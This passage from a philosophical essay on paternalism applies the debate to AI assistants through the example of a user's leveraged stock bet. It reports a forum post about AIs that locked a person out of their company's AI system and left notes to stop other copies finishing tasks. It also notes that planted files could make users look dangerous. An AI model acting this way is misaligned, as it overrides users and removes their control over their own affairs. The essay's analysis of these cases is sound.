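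The theory is most vulnerable where a person's refusal is casual. If the rider would just rather not bother with a helmet, a benefit of 50 is excluded from the calculation entirely, and it is hard to see why a weak preference should have so large an effect. *Paternalism and Exclusion* rejects the general strategy of treating a person's wellbeing as a reason that others may not act on. Daniel Groll defends an even stronger right, under which a competent adult is the only one who may act solely or mainly for his own good. Sheintul (2022), in *On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights*, argues that Groll has misidentified the right that adults have. Anyone who doubts objective moral facts would also have to find another basis for such rights.

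Parry's right would not rule out every ban, because some smokers would welcome one. Legislators could count a ban's benefits to smokers who want it and its harms to those who don't, but not its benefits to those who don't. They would therefore need to know how many smokers want a ban, which is easier to find out than how many are smoking by mistake.

### Honouring liberty or promoting it

Gerald Dworkin's main objection concerns the value of liberty. In his review of Conly's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he reads Mill as holding that liberty is part of a good life and not just a way to get one. Conly answers this reading by arguing that restricting people's liberty now may leave them with more of it later.

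Dworkin objects that Conly assumes the only way to respond to a value is to promote it, which means bringing about as much of it as possible. People can also honour a value by refusing to act against it. Someone who wants to promote honesty might tell one lie to stop three people from lying, but someone who honours honesty won't tell the lie. On Dworkin's reading, Mill thinks people can flourish as individuals only in a state that is bound to respect their liberty, except where they harm others. Such a state would not coerce people now to give them more freedom later. Dworkin compares this to democracy, whose defenders think badly informed people should still have a vote.

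Conly replies to Mill that leaving people alone doesn't make them independent. In the 1930s the psychologist Muzafer Sherif asked people to judge how far a point of light moved in a dark room. Their answers shifted towards those of their group, and they kept to the group's answer when he tested them alone afterwards. Conly argues that the state can help people resist this tendency. Mill himself thought the state should make parents educate their children. Conly also rejects the fear that paternalism would keep adults childlike, because she agrees with Aristotle that people get better at making good decisions through practice, even with guidance. She would rather have someone else assess food additives so that she can think about things that interest her.

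The point about additives is persuasive because few people care about making that choice themselves. The appeal to Aristotle is weaker. A pupil whose teacher guides her through a decision still practises deciding, but someone who can't buy cigarettes gets no practice in deciding whether to smoke.

Conly protects choices that people value making for themselves, such as whom to marry. But she and Dworkin disagree about someone who would happily let the state choose his diet, job and savings. Conly would see no loss if the state chose well. Dworkin seems committed to saying that the man has given up something central to a worthwhile life, even though he doesn't miss it. In this respect Dworkin is closer to perfectionism than Conly is.

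Dworkin thinks that honouring liberty is compatible with some paternalism. He asks whether the law should allow cigarettes, helicopter skiing, or cheap but less safe lawnmowers. Mill would never interfere, and Conly would do so whenever it best served people's ends. Dworkin would allow some interference if the rules reflected a certain ideal of the person. He explains why liberty matters more than Conly allows, but he gives legislators little help with particular laws because he doesn't say what his view implies for the lawnmowers.

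### Punishing people for imprudence

Criminal penalties raise a separate problem, because a criminal sentence condemns people as well as making them suffer. Dworkin's objection has three premises.

1. The state should punish only people who deserve blame.
2. People who are merely imprudent, and risk only their own interests, don't deserve blame for it.
3. Criminal laws against harming oneself punish such people.

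Therefore these laws are unjust, even if they work. Dworkin compares a reckless driver with a motorcyclist who rides without a helmet. The state can tell the driver that he endangered others and has given it the right to make an example of him. It could tell the rider only that he failed to respect himself, and Dworkin thinks it is "a stretch" to treat that like robbing a bank.

Conly accepts much of this. She compares punishing biased people to punishing a short man for being bad at reaching high shelves. Her own evidence makes the problem worse, since it is harder to blame someone for a natural weakness than for carelessness.

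She replies that paternalists would rarely need to punish the people they want to help. Punishment can give a thief a reason not to steal, but a person who harms himself usually has a reason to stop already. She also mocks the idea of dental police checking whether people have flossed, since they would be expensive and very annoying. She would regulate suppliers instead, by banning the manufacture and import of cigarettes or making restaurants serve smaller portions. She makes exceptions for mild penalties that prevent sudden and severe harm, such as fines for not wearing a seat belt. She defends those fines because they work, which doesn't show that anyone deserves them.

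Dworkin thinks pursuing sellers is an improvement but doesn't remove the difficulty. A cigarette manufacturer could ask why he was going to prison for supplying people who wanted his product and paid a lot for it. The state would have to answer that his customers were bad at making decisions and that jailing him was the most efficient way to protect them. Conly can't say that the manufacturer forced or tricked anyone, because she holds that smokers generally know the dangers and smoke voluntarily.

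She could point out that the law punishes people who sell prescription drugs without authorisation, and few people object. Dworkin himself suggests what may be the best defence, a principle of justice that everyone must comply with laws that efficiently promote welfare. Under it, the manufacturer would deserve punishment for breaking a fair law, whatever he sold. But the same principle would justify punishing smokers if the law forbade smoking, so it won't satisfy anyone who thinks that would be unjust.

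*Against Paternalism* predicts that even a ban aimed at manufacture would lead to the punishment of smokers. It cites the American war on drugs, which it says began with dealers and spread to people caught with a little marijuana, and notes that smuggling cigarettes between states can already bring five years in prison. Conly replies that moral disapproval drove the war on drugs, and that paternalists would have reason to stop when a law did more harm than good. The risk probably depends on how much people want the product. New York could enforce its trans fat rule against restaurants alone because diners were unlikely to buy trans fats on the black market, but many smokers would buy smuggled cigarettes.

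Dworkin notes that his objection applies only to punishment. The state could still tax an activity, require a permit for it, or have cars built so that they won't start until the driver fastens the seat belt. For the same reason, the objection would not apply to an AI assistant that blocked a payment without punishing anyone.

### Whether everyone is equally prone to error

Conly guards against rule by experts by claiming that neither education nor IQ separates the people who are prone to these errors from those who aren't. Less educated Americans do smoke more, but she points out that men smoke more than women and nobody concludes that men are less rational. The comparison shows that a gap in smoking doesn't prove a gap in reasoning, but it doesn't show that people reason equally well.

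In *Coercive paternalism and the intelligence continuum*, Cofnas (2020) accepts that coercion can be right when it prevents errors of reasoning, but disputes that everyone shares the same weakness.

1. Coercion may be appropriate when it stops people from harming themselves through errors of reasoning.
2. Some of these errors come from low general intelligence and not from cognitive biases.
3. General intelligence varies, and people with more of it can, in certain contexts, reason better about their own interests and other people's.

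Cofnas concludes that it may sometimes be appropriate to coerce less intelligent people to stop them from harming themselves. Anyone who believes that adults should have equal liberty has reason to treat this conclusion as an objection to Conly's starting point.

The evidence for applying it is uncertain. Cofnas cites a study by Satoshi Kanazawa, who used records of 17,419 babies born in Britain in 1958 and reported that childhood intelligence directly affected obesity at age 51. Even if he is right, a pattern across thousands of people is weak evidence about any one of them. Being overweight also doesn't show that someone has failed by their own standards, since they may have preferred the food to being thinner.

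Better evidence wouldn't remove the problem of principle. Liberals usually answer that everyone above a minimum level of competence has the same rights, however clever they are. Conly can't easily give this answer, because she argues that competence is a matter of degree and that no line marks where paternalism should stop.

Conly's efficiency condition also seems to favour unequal treatment. In the earlier example of a product that 70% of buyers bought by mistake, banning it for everyone gave a net gain of 0.3 per buyer. If a perfect and costless test could exempt the other 30%, the gain would rise to 1.2. Conly would have to reply that singling people out causes too much resentment and stigma, and that real tests make mistakes. She is probably right, but equal treatment would then depend on how upset people were at being singled out.

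*Paternalistic Discrimination* (2024) raises the firmer objection that such policies selectively deny some people's moral power over their own good. It argues that this is disrespectful even to people who benefit, though stronger reasons might outweigh the disrespect. It also describes a dilemma that arises when social groups face different risks. If a legislature restricts only the group at greater risk, it treats people unequally, and if it restricts everyone, it limits people who need less protection.

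Voting raises a similar difficulty, because Conly wants elected legislatures to make the rules. A paper excerpted on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, argues that if bias justifies interfering with what people buy, it also justifies interfering with how they vote, so paternalists must interfere less with purchases or more with votes. Conly can answer that people are away from temptation when they vote and that elections let them get rid of bad laws. This is a good reason to keep elections, but it makes the right to vote depend on its results, as other liberties do in her view.

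Some philosophers think that both coercing people and leaving them alone can fail to treat them as equals, because neither requires anyone to consider their reasons. They think officials should argue with people about what is good for them and be open to losing the argument. The sociologist Loïc Wacquant studied professional boxers on the South Side of Chicago and found that most knew the business exploited them. They stayed because they thought exploitation was unavoidable, because boxers don't have to flatter a boss to win, and because each expected to be the one who became rich and famous.

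A boxer may hope to become rich and famous, which looks like optimism bias, but he may also prefer boxing to other jobs because he doesn't have to flatter a boss, which is a good reason. An official who banned boxing after reading the injury figures might never learn of that reason, while one who left boxers alone would not challenge their optimism. Conly would say that many boxers would still believe they were the exception after hearing the odds. But a boxer who argues with an official at least has a chance to show that his choice is not a mistake.

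## How an AI assistant can prevent a choice, with or without prior consent

An official who bans boxing never hears from most boxers. An AI assistant deals with one user at a time and receives an order just before it takes effect, so it can respond in ways that a general law can't.

Suppose Daniel, a 48-year-old electrician, has $90,000 in savings and an assistant that can move his money and place trades. He tells it to bet all of his savings on the American stock market rising, at ten times leverage. Leverage means betting with borrowed money, so his $90,000 would control shares worth $900,000. A 1% rise would earn him $9,000, and a 10% fall would wipe out his savings. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by more than 10% in two days in April 2025.

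### From a warning to a block

The assistant could warn Daniel that a 10% fall would cost him everything, and place the order if he still wants it. It could also ask why he wants the bet, and place the order whatever he answers. Either step would take only a minute of his time.

The assistant could also hold the order for three days or decline to place it. Daniel could still place the bet himself in his broker's app, so he would be no worse off than someone without an assistant. The assistant would be blocking him if it interfered with his ability to bet without its help, for example by changing the password to his brokerage account, locking his savings in a one-month deposit, or canceling an order he had placed by hand.

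The assistant could also tell someone else, such as Daniel's wife or his bank.

| What the assistant does | Can Daniel still bet tonight? | Is it coercive? |
|---|---|---|
| Warns him | Yes, through the assistant | No |
| Asks for his reason | Yes, through the assistant | No |
| Holds the order for three days | Yes, by placing it himself | Not while he can place it himself |
| Declines to place the order | Yes, by placing it himself | Not while he can place it himself |
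| Blocks the other routes | No | Yes |
| Tells his wife or his bank | Yes, unless they stop him | Not by itself |

These steps can't be ranked neatly from mild to severe. Telling Daniel's wife removes none of his options, but it breaks a confidence and can't be undone, whereas a three-day block is temporary. Telling the bank could lead to a block if the bank then freezes his account. Threatening to tell his wife unless he drops the bet would work like a penalty.

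Declining isn't always paternalistic either. An assistant that refuses because the transfer looks like money laundering is not acting for Daniel's own good.

### When declining amounts to blocking

A friend who won't drive Daniel to a casino isn't coercing him if he can take the bus. Similarly, an assistant that declines to place a bet for Daniel takes a little of his time, as a small tax would take a little of his money. It will stop him only if he doesn't want the bet enough to spend ten minutes placing it himself.

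This holds only if Daniel knows that the assistant hasn't placed the order, knows another way to place it, and can do so before the opportunity passes. If the assistant falsely reported the order as complete, he would have no reason to open the app and place it himself, so the lie would block him as effectively as a changed password.

Sometimes a user has no usable alternative. Daniel might be blind and unable to use his broker's app with his screen reader. Or his broker might accept orders only from assistants, and every assistant on the market might follow the same rule. In these cases, declining has the same effect as blocking, and the developer needs to justify it as a block. Common law similarly required ferry operators and innkeepers to serve any traveller they had room for, partly because a traveller might have nowhere else to go.

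Developers can keep an assistant's refusal from preventing a choice by leaving a manual route open and having the assistant point to it. Similarly, British doctors who refuse a treatment on grounds of conscience must make sure that the patient has enough information to see another doctor.

### What developers tell their assistants to do

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents on how their models should behave, and both tell the models to leave a decision like Daniel's to the user. In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic asks its Claude models to treat people as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them". Conly thinks the research on bias has refuted a view of human nature close to this one.

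In the document's example, a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong. Claude may object but should then try to fix it the user's way. Similarly, when a legal activity would endanger only the user, Claude should weigh the user's welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to care about users' long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic". Under Sunstein's wide definition, even a warning given for Daniel's own good is paternalistic, so Askell and colleagues are presumably ruling out only stronger measures.

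The newest version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it is organised around five values that include faithfulness to human intent and minimizing harm. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the Model Spec's warning that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse".

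OpenAI wants its models to consider how a user might react to overlooked consequences or to a chance to think again. For example, a model can point out that the user might later regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user would decide as a decision the user has already made. The assistant may therefore work out what a calmer Daniel would want, as behavioural economists do when they imagine people without their biases, but it may use the answer only to give him something to think about.

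In one example from the previous year's version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a user is frightened because a stranger is hanging around outside. The assistant should advise calling the emergency services, but it would be "overstepping" if it called the police itself. An assistant must also stay within the tasks it has agreed with the user, even when going further seems to be in the user's interest, so changing Daniel's password to protect him would break that rule. Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found the new one similar in philosophy and practice, although users can now override the rule that a model should limit the side effects of its actions.

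OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives one reason for this restraint. If the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions on a very broad scale. The same reasoning applies to views about what is good for Daniel. Conly could accept much of this reasoning, because she gives the power to coerce to elected legislatures, not private parties.

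### Exceptions for self-harm, mania and minors

In the 2025 version, users cannot override the rule that the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm". The assistant should not describe methods of suicide. If someone says they have lost their job, can't pay the rent and want to know where to buy a rope, the assistant should express concern and suggest a helpline, without naming a shop.

In another example, closer to Daniel's case, a user who has gone two nights without sleep feels near to universal truths and asks for the cheapest flights to Iceland tomorrow. The assistant should suggest rest and a talk with a professional or someone they trust, and not search for flights. If Daniel had ordered his bet in that state, then by the same reasoning the assistant should hold off. Mill allowed others to use force on a person too excited to reflect. OpenAI asks for less, since the user can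 still book the flight without the assistant.

Some of OpenAI's measures for minors are coercive. Its *Model Release Notes* describe principles added in December 2025 for users aged 13 to 17, under which the assistant should refuse to help conceal harm and should encourage teenagers to involve their parents. Here the assistant is still only declining and advising. But parents who link their account to their teenager's can also set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and OpenAI can notify them if it detects signs of possible self-harm. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in September 2025 that if a user under 18 was thinking of suicide, the company would try to contact the parents, or the authorities if it couldn't reach the parents and harm was imminent. Mill excluded children from his principle, so these measures don't conflict with it.

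OpenAI may report an adult's conversation to the police if a human reviewer finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm. In August 2025, the company said it was not reporting cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy, so its most coercive measure for adults at that time was meant to protect other people.

### Refusing without acting against the user

Some assistants have done more than decline a task. *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively*, a post by hadad (2026) on the forum LessWrong, describes an AI that locked someone out of their own company's AI system for more than 24 hours, and agents that leave notes to stop other copies of themselves from finishing a task. The post argues that an assistant should stop, tell the user that it can't continue, and do nothing else, leaving the company that provides it to decide whether to ban an account or alert the authorities.

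The post is mainly about users who might harm others, but two of its arguments apply at least as well to Daniel. One is that if an assistant locks out users who seem dangerous, an attacker can use a planted file or a crafted email to make an innocent user look dangerous. An attacker could likewise plant messages that make Daniel seem to be in a gambling crisis, so that the assistant cuts him off from his own money.

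The other argument is about appeals. Developers train assistants to stand by a refusal because people who want to misuse them also argue persuasively. This does limited damage when the assistant has only declined a request, since Daniel can go elsewhere. But if it has locked his account by mistake, his explanation may sound just like the excuses the developer trained it to ignore.

The post also argues that malicious users can isolate an assistant so that it can't lock them out, which leaves honest users as the ones who get locked out. This applies less well to self-harm. Daniel hasn't planned a way around a block, so one might well stop him that evening. The post doesn't estimate how often destructive refusals happen, and it allows that there may be very extreme cases where an assistant should work against someone.

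Users seem to draw a similar line. In a field study of 305 people and 23 everyday scenarios, Mihale-Wilson (2025), in *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS*, found broad acceptance of gentler methods, which she calls soft paternalism, and consistent resistance to assistants that acted fully on their own. People objected to such actions even when they didn't think their autonomy was reduced, so loss of freedom can't be the whole explanation. They may have worried that the assistant would get things wrong. Reactions to everyday scenarios are weak evidence about emergencies, because someone who dislikes an assistant that reorders groceries unasked might still want it to stop a ruinous bet.

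### Singapore's restriction orders

Singapore passed the Protection from Scams Act in January 2025 for people who are about to lose their savings to a scam and won't be persuaded to stop. The Act took effect on 1 July 2025. People in Singapore lost about S$1.1 billion to scams in 2024, and in more than 80% of the reported cases the victims transferred the money themselves. Password checks do little to stop such transfers, because the person giving the instruction really is the customer.

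Under the Act, the police can order banks to restrict a customer's account. An officer must have reason to believe that the customer will transfer money to a scammer, withdraw money to hand over, or borrow for the scammer's benefit, and must consider the order necessary to protect the customer. The government said that the police would use these orders as a last resort, after trying and failing to persuade the customer. The Act covers only scams carried out by phone or online.

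An order stops transfers, cash withdrawals and new credit, but the person can ask the police for money for living expenses and bills. It lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it five times by up to 30 days each, for a maximum of 180 days. The person can appeal to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final.

The orders are coercive, but most of them are soft paternalism because the person they restrict has been deceived. A woman who sends her savings to a fiancé she has met only online wants to help him and marry him. If he doesn't exist, the transfer can't achieve either aim. The police have told her he doesn't exist, but she doesn't believe them, just as Conly's friend didn't believe Conly about the antifreeze. Her choice is therefore still uninformed, despite the warning.

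The police can usually act without knowing how much the woman values the marriage. By the same calculation as for Ruth's restaurant, if the chance that the fiancé is real is 1%, sending the money makes sense only if her gain from a real fiancé is more than 99 times her loss to a fraud. That is unlikely whatever her values are. Daniel's bet might have an even chance of paying off, in which case it makes sense if the gain from winning matters more to him than the loss, and only he can say whether it does. The argument for Singapore's law therefore doesn't extend to Daniel unless someone has deceived him, for instance by telling him that the bet can't lose.

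Some victims are harder to classify. A lonely man may half suspect that the woman who writes to him every day is a fraud, but prefer paying her to losing her company. Stopping him is closer to hard paternalism, because the money buys something he wants. The police can also mistake a genuine but unusual relationship for a fraud, and the person they stop can appeal only to the head of the same police force. However, the Act can also be justified on grounds other than the victim's welfare, because his money would help criminals cheat other people.

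### Blocks requested in advance

Daniel could also ask for a block himself. This would be a commitment device, a restriction that someone accepts in advance to limit their own later choices. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. Daniel might tell his assistant in January never to put more than $5,000 into leveraged bets, whatever he says later.

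Under the Stanford Encyclopedia's definition, paternalism is interference without consent, so enforcing Daniel's rule in June might not be paternalistic. It would still be coercive on the night, because he would want to bet and be unable to. Parry's objection that nobody may impose a benefit on someone who has rejected it also becomes harder to apply, because Daniel accepted the benefit in January and rejects it in June. His earlier decision is not always the wiser one, since by June he may have inherited a fortune and be able to afford the loss.

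Mill's reason for not enforcing slavery contracts suggests that someone who agrees to a restriction should be able to get free of it again. An assistant can allow this by applying requests for a tighter restriction at once and requests for a looser one after a week. As with O'Donoghue and Rabin's advance licences, the delay removes the temptation, so Daniel would leave the restriction alone if he had only been carried away, but would loosen it and wait the week if he had come into a fortune. Like the licences, the rule doesn't help if Daniel is wrong about the odds.

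An ordinary instruction to an assistant is a poor way to set up such a block. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI ranks instructions by who gives them, and when two come from the same person, the later one overrides the earlier. Daniel's order in June would therefore cancel his request in January. The block would hold only if the developer built it into the product at a level above the user's messages or another institution enforced it.

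Some banks already let customers restrict their own transactions in advance. Several British banks let customers block card payments to gambling companies, and the block stays on for 48 or 72 hours after a customer asks to remove it. Singapore's largest banks let customers lock savings so that nobody can transfer them out online, which offers some protection without a police restriction order. These tools are much easier to justify than such orders because the customer chose them.

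### What trials of commitment devices found

Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin ran the best-known trial with a rural bank in the Philippines and published it in 2006. They randomly chose some of the bank's existing or former customers and offered them an account that locked their deposits until they reached a date or savings goal they had chosen. The account paid no more interest than an ordinary one, so the lock was the only reason to prefer it.

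About 28% of the customers offered the account accepted. After a year, average balances had grown by 81 percentage points more among customers who received the offer than in the control group. This average includes customers who turned the account down, so if the offer did nothing for them, the effect on those who accepted was more than three times as large. Women whose answers in an earlier survey suggested present bias were more likely to accept, which suggests that some of them knew they had this bias.

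Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman later tried a stricter device with smokers in the Philippines. Smokers paid their own money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and those who failed lost it to charity. Smokers who were offered the account were 3 percentage points more likely to pass than those who weren't, and the difference remained in a surprise test at 12 months. Only 11% of those offered the account signed up, so the effect on those who did was probably about 27 points.

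Scott Halpern and colleagues (2015) compared deposits with rewards in an American trial of 2,538 people, mainly employees of the pharmacy company CVS Caremark and their relatives and friends. Some could earn $800 for quitting smoking. Others had to put down $150 of their own money, which they would get back with a further $650 if they quit. About 90% of those offered the reward accepted it, compared with 13.7% of those asked for a deposit. After six months, 15.7% of the reward group had quit, against 10.2% of the deposit group. But among people who would accept either scheme, the researchers estimated that deposits raised the quitting rate by 13 percentage points more than rewards did.

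Commitment devices can also hurt the people who choose them. Anett John offered bank customers in the Philippines a contract to save in regular instalments and let them set their own penalty for missing payments. The contract raised savings on average, but 55% of those who signed up defaulted. Many had apparently foreseen that they would need a penalty but chose one too weak to keep them to the plan.

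Gambling self-exclusion is the closest precedent for the block Daniel might request. Gamblers ask to be banned, and operators have to turn them away. British gamblers can sign up to GAMSTOP, a national scheme that all licensed online operators have had to join since 2020. Gamblers choose to be excluded for six months, one year or five years, and can't cancel before the period ends. More than half a million people had registered by the end of 2024.

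The evidence for self-exclusion is weaker than the evidence from the savings trials. Sarah Nelson and colleagues (2010) interviewed 113 people who had banned themselves from Missouri's casinos four to ten years earlier. Most had gambled less and had fewer gambling problems since. But the study had no control group, and people tend to sign up when their gambling is at its worst, so some would have improved anyway. Half of those who tried to get back into a Missouri casino succeeded, which suggests much of the benefit came from the decision to sign up, or from the treatment some sought afterwards, rather than from the ban itself. An assistant or bank that checks every payment could enforce a ban much better than casino staff, though gamblers could still turn to cash or unlicensed sites.

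### Why people turn restrictions down

Most of the people in these trials refused to bind themselves. Conly could say that they failed to foresee their lapses, an antipaternalist could say that they didn't want the restriction, and both could be right. In the earlier example, someone with a β of 0.7 gives in to a pleasure worth 10 now that causes a harm of 12 later. If he believes that his β is 0.9, he expects to feel the harm as 10.8 and to resist, so he sees no point in a restriction. He would ask for one only if he thought his β was below about 0.83.

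Another person might know his β exactly and still refuse a block. Suppose the pleasure is sometimes worth 15, which leaves him better off by 3, and otherwise worth 10, which leaves him worse off by 2. A block would stop him every time. If the pleasure is worth 15 on more than 40% of occasions, he is better off without the block, even though he will sometimes give in when he shouldn't.

A smoker who expects to fail has good reason to refuse a deposit contract, since he would expect to lose his money. The 86% who turned down the deposit in Halpern's trial may therefore include some of the most realistic smokers. A block carries no fine for trying to get round it, so refusing a free and effective block is better evidence than refusing a deposit contract that someone doesn't want a restriction, or doesn't think they need one.

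Accepting a restriction isn't reliable evidence either. Mariana Carrera and colleagues (2022) offered 1,248 gym members contracts that paid them only if they went to the gym often enough, though they could have had the same money unconditionally. Many accepted, but about half of those who accepted a contract to go more often also accepted one to go less often, which makes little sense if they were trying to control themselves. When the researchers made members more aware of their present bias, demand for the contracts fell, perhaps because members realised they might miss the target and lose the money.

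A better test is to ask people for a forecast and compare it with what they do. Suppose Daniel sets a limit of $500 a month on risky bets and turns down his assistant's offer to block bets above it. The assistant could ask how often he expects to break the limit in the next three months. If he says twice, breaks it twice and still doesn't want a block, he probably accepts the lapses in order to keep his freedom. If he says never and breaks it every month, he didn't foresee the lapses. The assistant could then show him the record and offer the block again. If he accepts, he probably refused the first time because he didn't foresee the lapses.

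Showing people a record of their earlier lapses works for choices they make repeatedly, such as smoking, snacking and small bets. Daniel can lose his life savings only once, so there will be no earlier lapses to show him. His smaller bets are the nearest evidence, but a man who breaks a $500 limit every month may still never think of betting $90,000.

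## Whether AI assistants strengthen the case for coercion

Daniel never asked his assistant for a block, so blocking his bet would need a justification like Conly's. Coercion by an assistant could be easier to defend than coercion by the legislatures she wrote about, because an assistant could leave alone the people who aren't making a mistake. But it could also be less necessary, because an assistant can advise each user and argue with them.

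AI assistants have no bearing on Conly's first premise, that people have aims of their own and live better when they achieve them. They could affect the rest of her argument, which concerns how people err, whether gentler methods fail, what liberty is worth to people who choose badly, and whether coercion does more good than harm.

### Judging a choice by the user's own plans

A law has to rely on aims that nearly everyone shares, such as health and staying out of debt, but an assistant can keep a record of one person's aims. Suppose Daniel told his assistant in March that he wanted to pay off his mortgage by 55, and has asked it every month since how close he is. If he then asks it to place a bet, the assistant can point to a goal he set himself. This partly answers the complaint that paternalists impose their own ranking of values on people.

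The assistant can also remind Daniel of his goal when he places the order, whereas a school lesson about risk would have come thirty years too early. Conly wants citizens to make laws while they are away from temptation. Daniel could similarly state a goal on a quiet Sunday, and the assistant could remind him of it on the night he wants to bet.

Daniel's recorded goals are incomplete, though. He talks to his assistant about the mortgage because it handles the payments, but he may never have mentioned how badly he wants to stop climbing ladders for a living. When an old goal conflicts with a new order, the assistant has the same knowledge problem as an official, but it can ask him which one he would rather give up.

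### Predicting what a user will choose or regret

To block Daniel without asking, an assistant would have to predict what he would choose if he thought it through, or whether he would regret the bet. Researchers have tested how well language models make such predictions about particular people.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested "digital twins", language models built to answer questions as a particular person would. Each twin had its human's answers to more than 500 questions on topics including personality, finances and reasoning. In 19 studies, the researchers asked the people and their twins new questions, such as whether they would share a certain article or apply for a certain job. The twins' answers correlated with the people's at about 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match. Peng and colleagues compare this to the correlation between height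 and intelligence.

They also measured how close each answer came to the real one. The twins scored 74.8%, models given only 14 basic facts about each person, such as age and income, scored 74.6%, and random answers scored 62.9%. Hundreds of extra answers added almost nothing by this measure, though they did raise the correlation from 0.145.

The twins were also more rational than the people they imitated. But a twin that captures so little of what is distinctive about Daniel is closer to a sensible stranger than to the unbiased Daniel a paternalist might take it for. Its advice would be weak evidence of how much he wants to change his life.

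More recent models do better. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chiron, a model trained on questionnaires, personal writing and experimental results to predict individuals' answers and choices. Its average accuracy across 29 areas was 50%, compared with 39% to 42% for leading general-purpose models. But a model that is wrong half the time about a person's answers and choices is a poor basis for overruling that person about their savings.

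A model can also look better at this than it is, because most people are close to average in most respects and it can score well by predicting the typical answer for everybody. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) warns that low average error is not in itself evidence that a model has captured an individual. Many of the models it tested stayed close to what is typical of people, and the clearest exception, GPT-4, succeeded only in some respects. A model that falls back on typical answers would do worst with people like Ruth, whose unusual aims a paternalist most needs to recognise.

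Other researchers try to infer people's motives from what they do. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who has ChatGPT do her homework although she wants to master the subject, which is very close to what Conly means by choosing bad means to one's own ends. The paper's system looks for patterns across days of computer use and suggests an explanation for them. On a scale from −3 to 3, its inferences scored 1.17 for depth, against −0.37 for an earlier method, but 1.30 for accuracy, against the earlier method's 1.72.

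Twelve people let an agent watch their computer use for at least four days. They rated its suggestions as better at addressing their underlying needs when it used inferences about their motives. This is promising for advice, because users can ignore a suggestion based on a wrong guess about their motives, but they couldn't ignore a block based on the same guess.

In *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026), 21 people, mostly undergraduates, wore smartwatches for a week and reported how much they regretted each session on social media. The gap between the time they meant to spend and the time they thought they had spent predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did. This supports Conly's view that people can fail by their own standards, and suggests an assistant should ask what a user intends before it judges what they do.

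The researchers were less successful at predicting regret before a session began. They scored their method by how often it ranked a more regretted session above a less regretted one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. It scored 0.74 and met their standard for individual use with only 5 of 19 people. People also made these choices dozens of times in a week, whereas a model would have to infer Daniel's regret about a single bet from other people's regret.

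The evidence that many errors are predictable in a population, as Conly claims, is stronger than the evidence that they can be predicted in one person. An assistant could probably notice that an order conflicts with something Daniel told it, but it could not yet predict with much confidence that he would regret the bet.

### Choice engines

Conly's case for coercion depends on the failure of gentler methods, and Sunstein thinks AI could make those methods work much better. He cites evidence that measures aimed at everyone often affect the wrong people. Calorie labels, for example, seem to affect people without self-control problems more than people who have them (Sunstein, 2024, *Brave New World?*). Graphic warnings on sugary drinks have the same flaw, and taxes and bans can too. People in one large sample would have paid about $1 on average to avoid seeing the warnings.

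Sunstein proposes "choice engines", software that asks people about their situation and preferences and then recommends options. Someone buying a laptop might give a price limit, a maximum weight and a minimum battery life, and get a short list. He is mainly interested in AI versions that the law authorises or requires, and that help people allow for costs they would otherwise neglect.

Sunstein's main example is cars. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues found that American buyers gave a dollar of future fuel costs only as much weight as 16 to 39 cents of the purchase price. A choice engine could show a buyer that a car costing $800 more would save $8,000 over ten years. The buyer could still choose any other car, perhaps because they needed a large one or loved a fast one. Sunstein accepts that present bias might justify compulsory fuel economy standards, but he calls mandates crude because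 buyers differ. He thinks choice engines might be a better alternative or might help people choose within the rules.

But in one study he cites, researchers tried hard to inform buyers about fuel economy, and the buyers did not choose different cars. Either these buyers were not making a mistake, or the information did not correct it. A choice engine goes beyond information by ranking the options for a particular person, but that may not be enough for someone who knows the facts and doesn't apply them, as Conly says of smokers.

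A choice engine can also be coercive. Sunstein describes a moderately paternalistic engine for pensions that asks "are you sure you want to?" and requires extra clicks before anyone can choose a high-fee plan. A highly paternalistic one might forbid every plan except the one it rated best. He prefers engines that leave options open because people's tastes and values vary, which is also his reason for preferring nudges to bans.

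In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) argues that choice engines can serve liberal aims by helping people overcome ignorance and bias while preserving their autonomy and respecting their dignity, and that personalisation makes this easier. He also writes that illiberal AI is already "in place". He warns that designers could use choice engines to exploit people's biases, and he wants legal safeguards against this.

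Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, an essay in reply, argues that the danger would remain even if the designers meant well. A choice engine steers people towards what they would choose if they were informed and unbiased, so it has to treat some of a person's inclinations as biases and others as preferences. The essay argues that this decision passes from the person to the engine. If a woman follows its recommendations for ten years, they will have shaped what she wants, and they will seem to have matched her wants all along. The essay concludes that an option to refuse does not protect her control over her own standards.

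This is a serious objection to choice engines, but it doesn't favour coercion. An assistant that blocked choices would also have to separate biases from preferences, and the user could no longer refuse. The same problem makes Conly's condition that a law must serve people's actual ends harder to apply, because after ten years of recommendations it would be hard to say which of the woman's ends she had formed herself.

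### Whether persuasion is now strong enough

Conly's low opinion of advice rests on the kinds of advice available in 2013. In her introduction, she describes it as telling ourselves things that "by and large we already know", for example in newspaper articles. Unlike an article or a cigarette packet, an AI assistant can respond to a person's reasoning. If Daniel told his assistant that the market always recovers, it could reply that a bet at ten times leverage may be wiped out long before the recovery comes.

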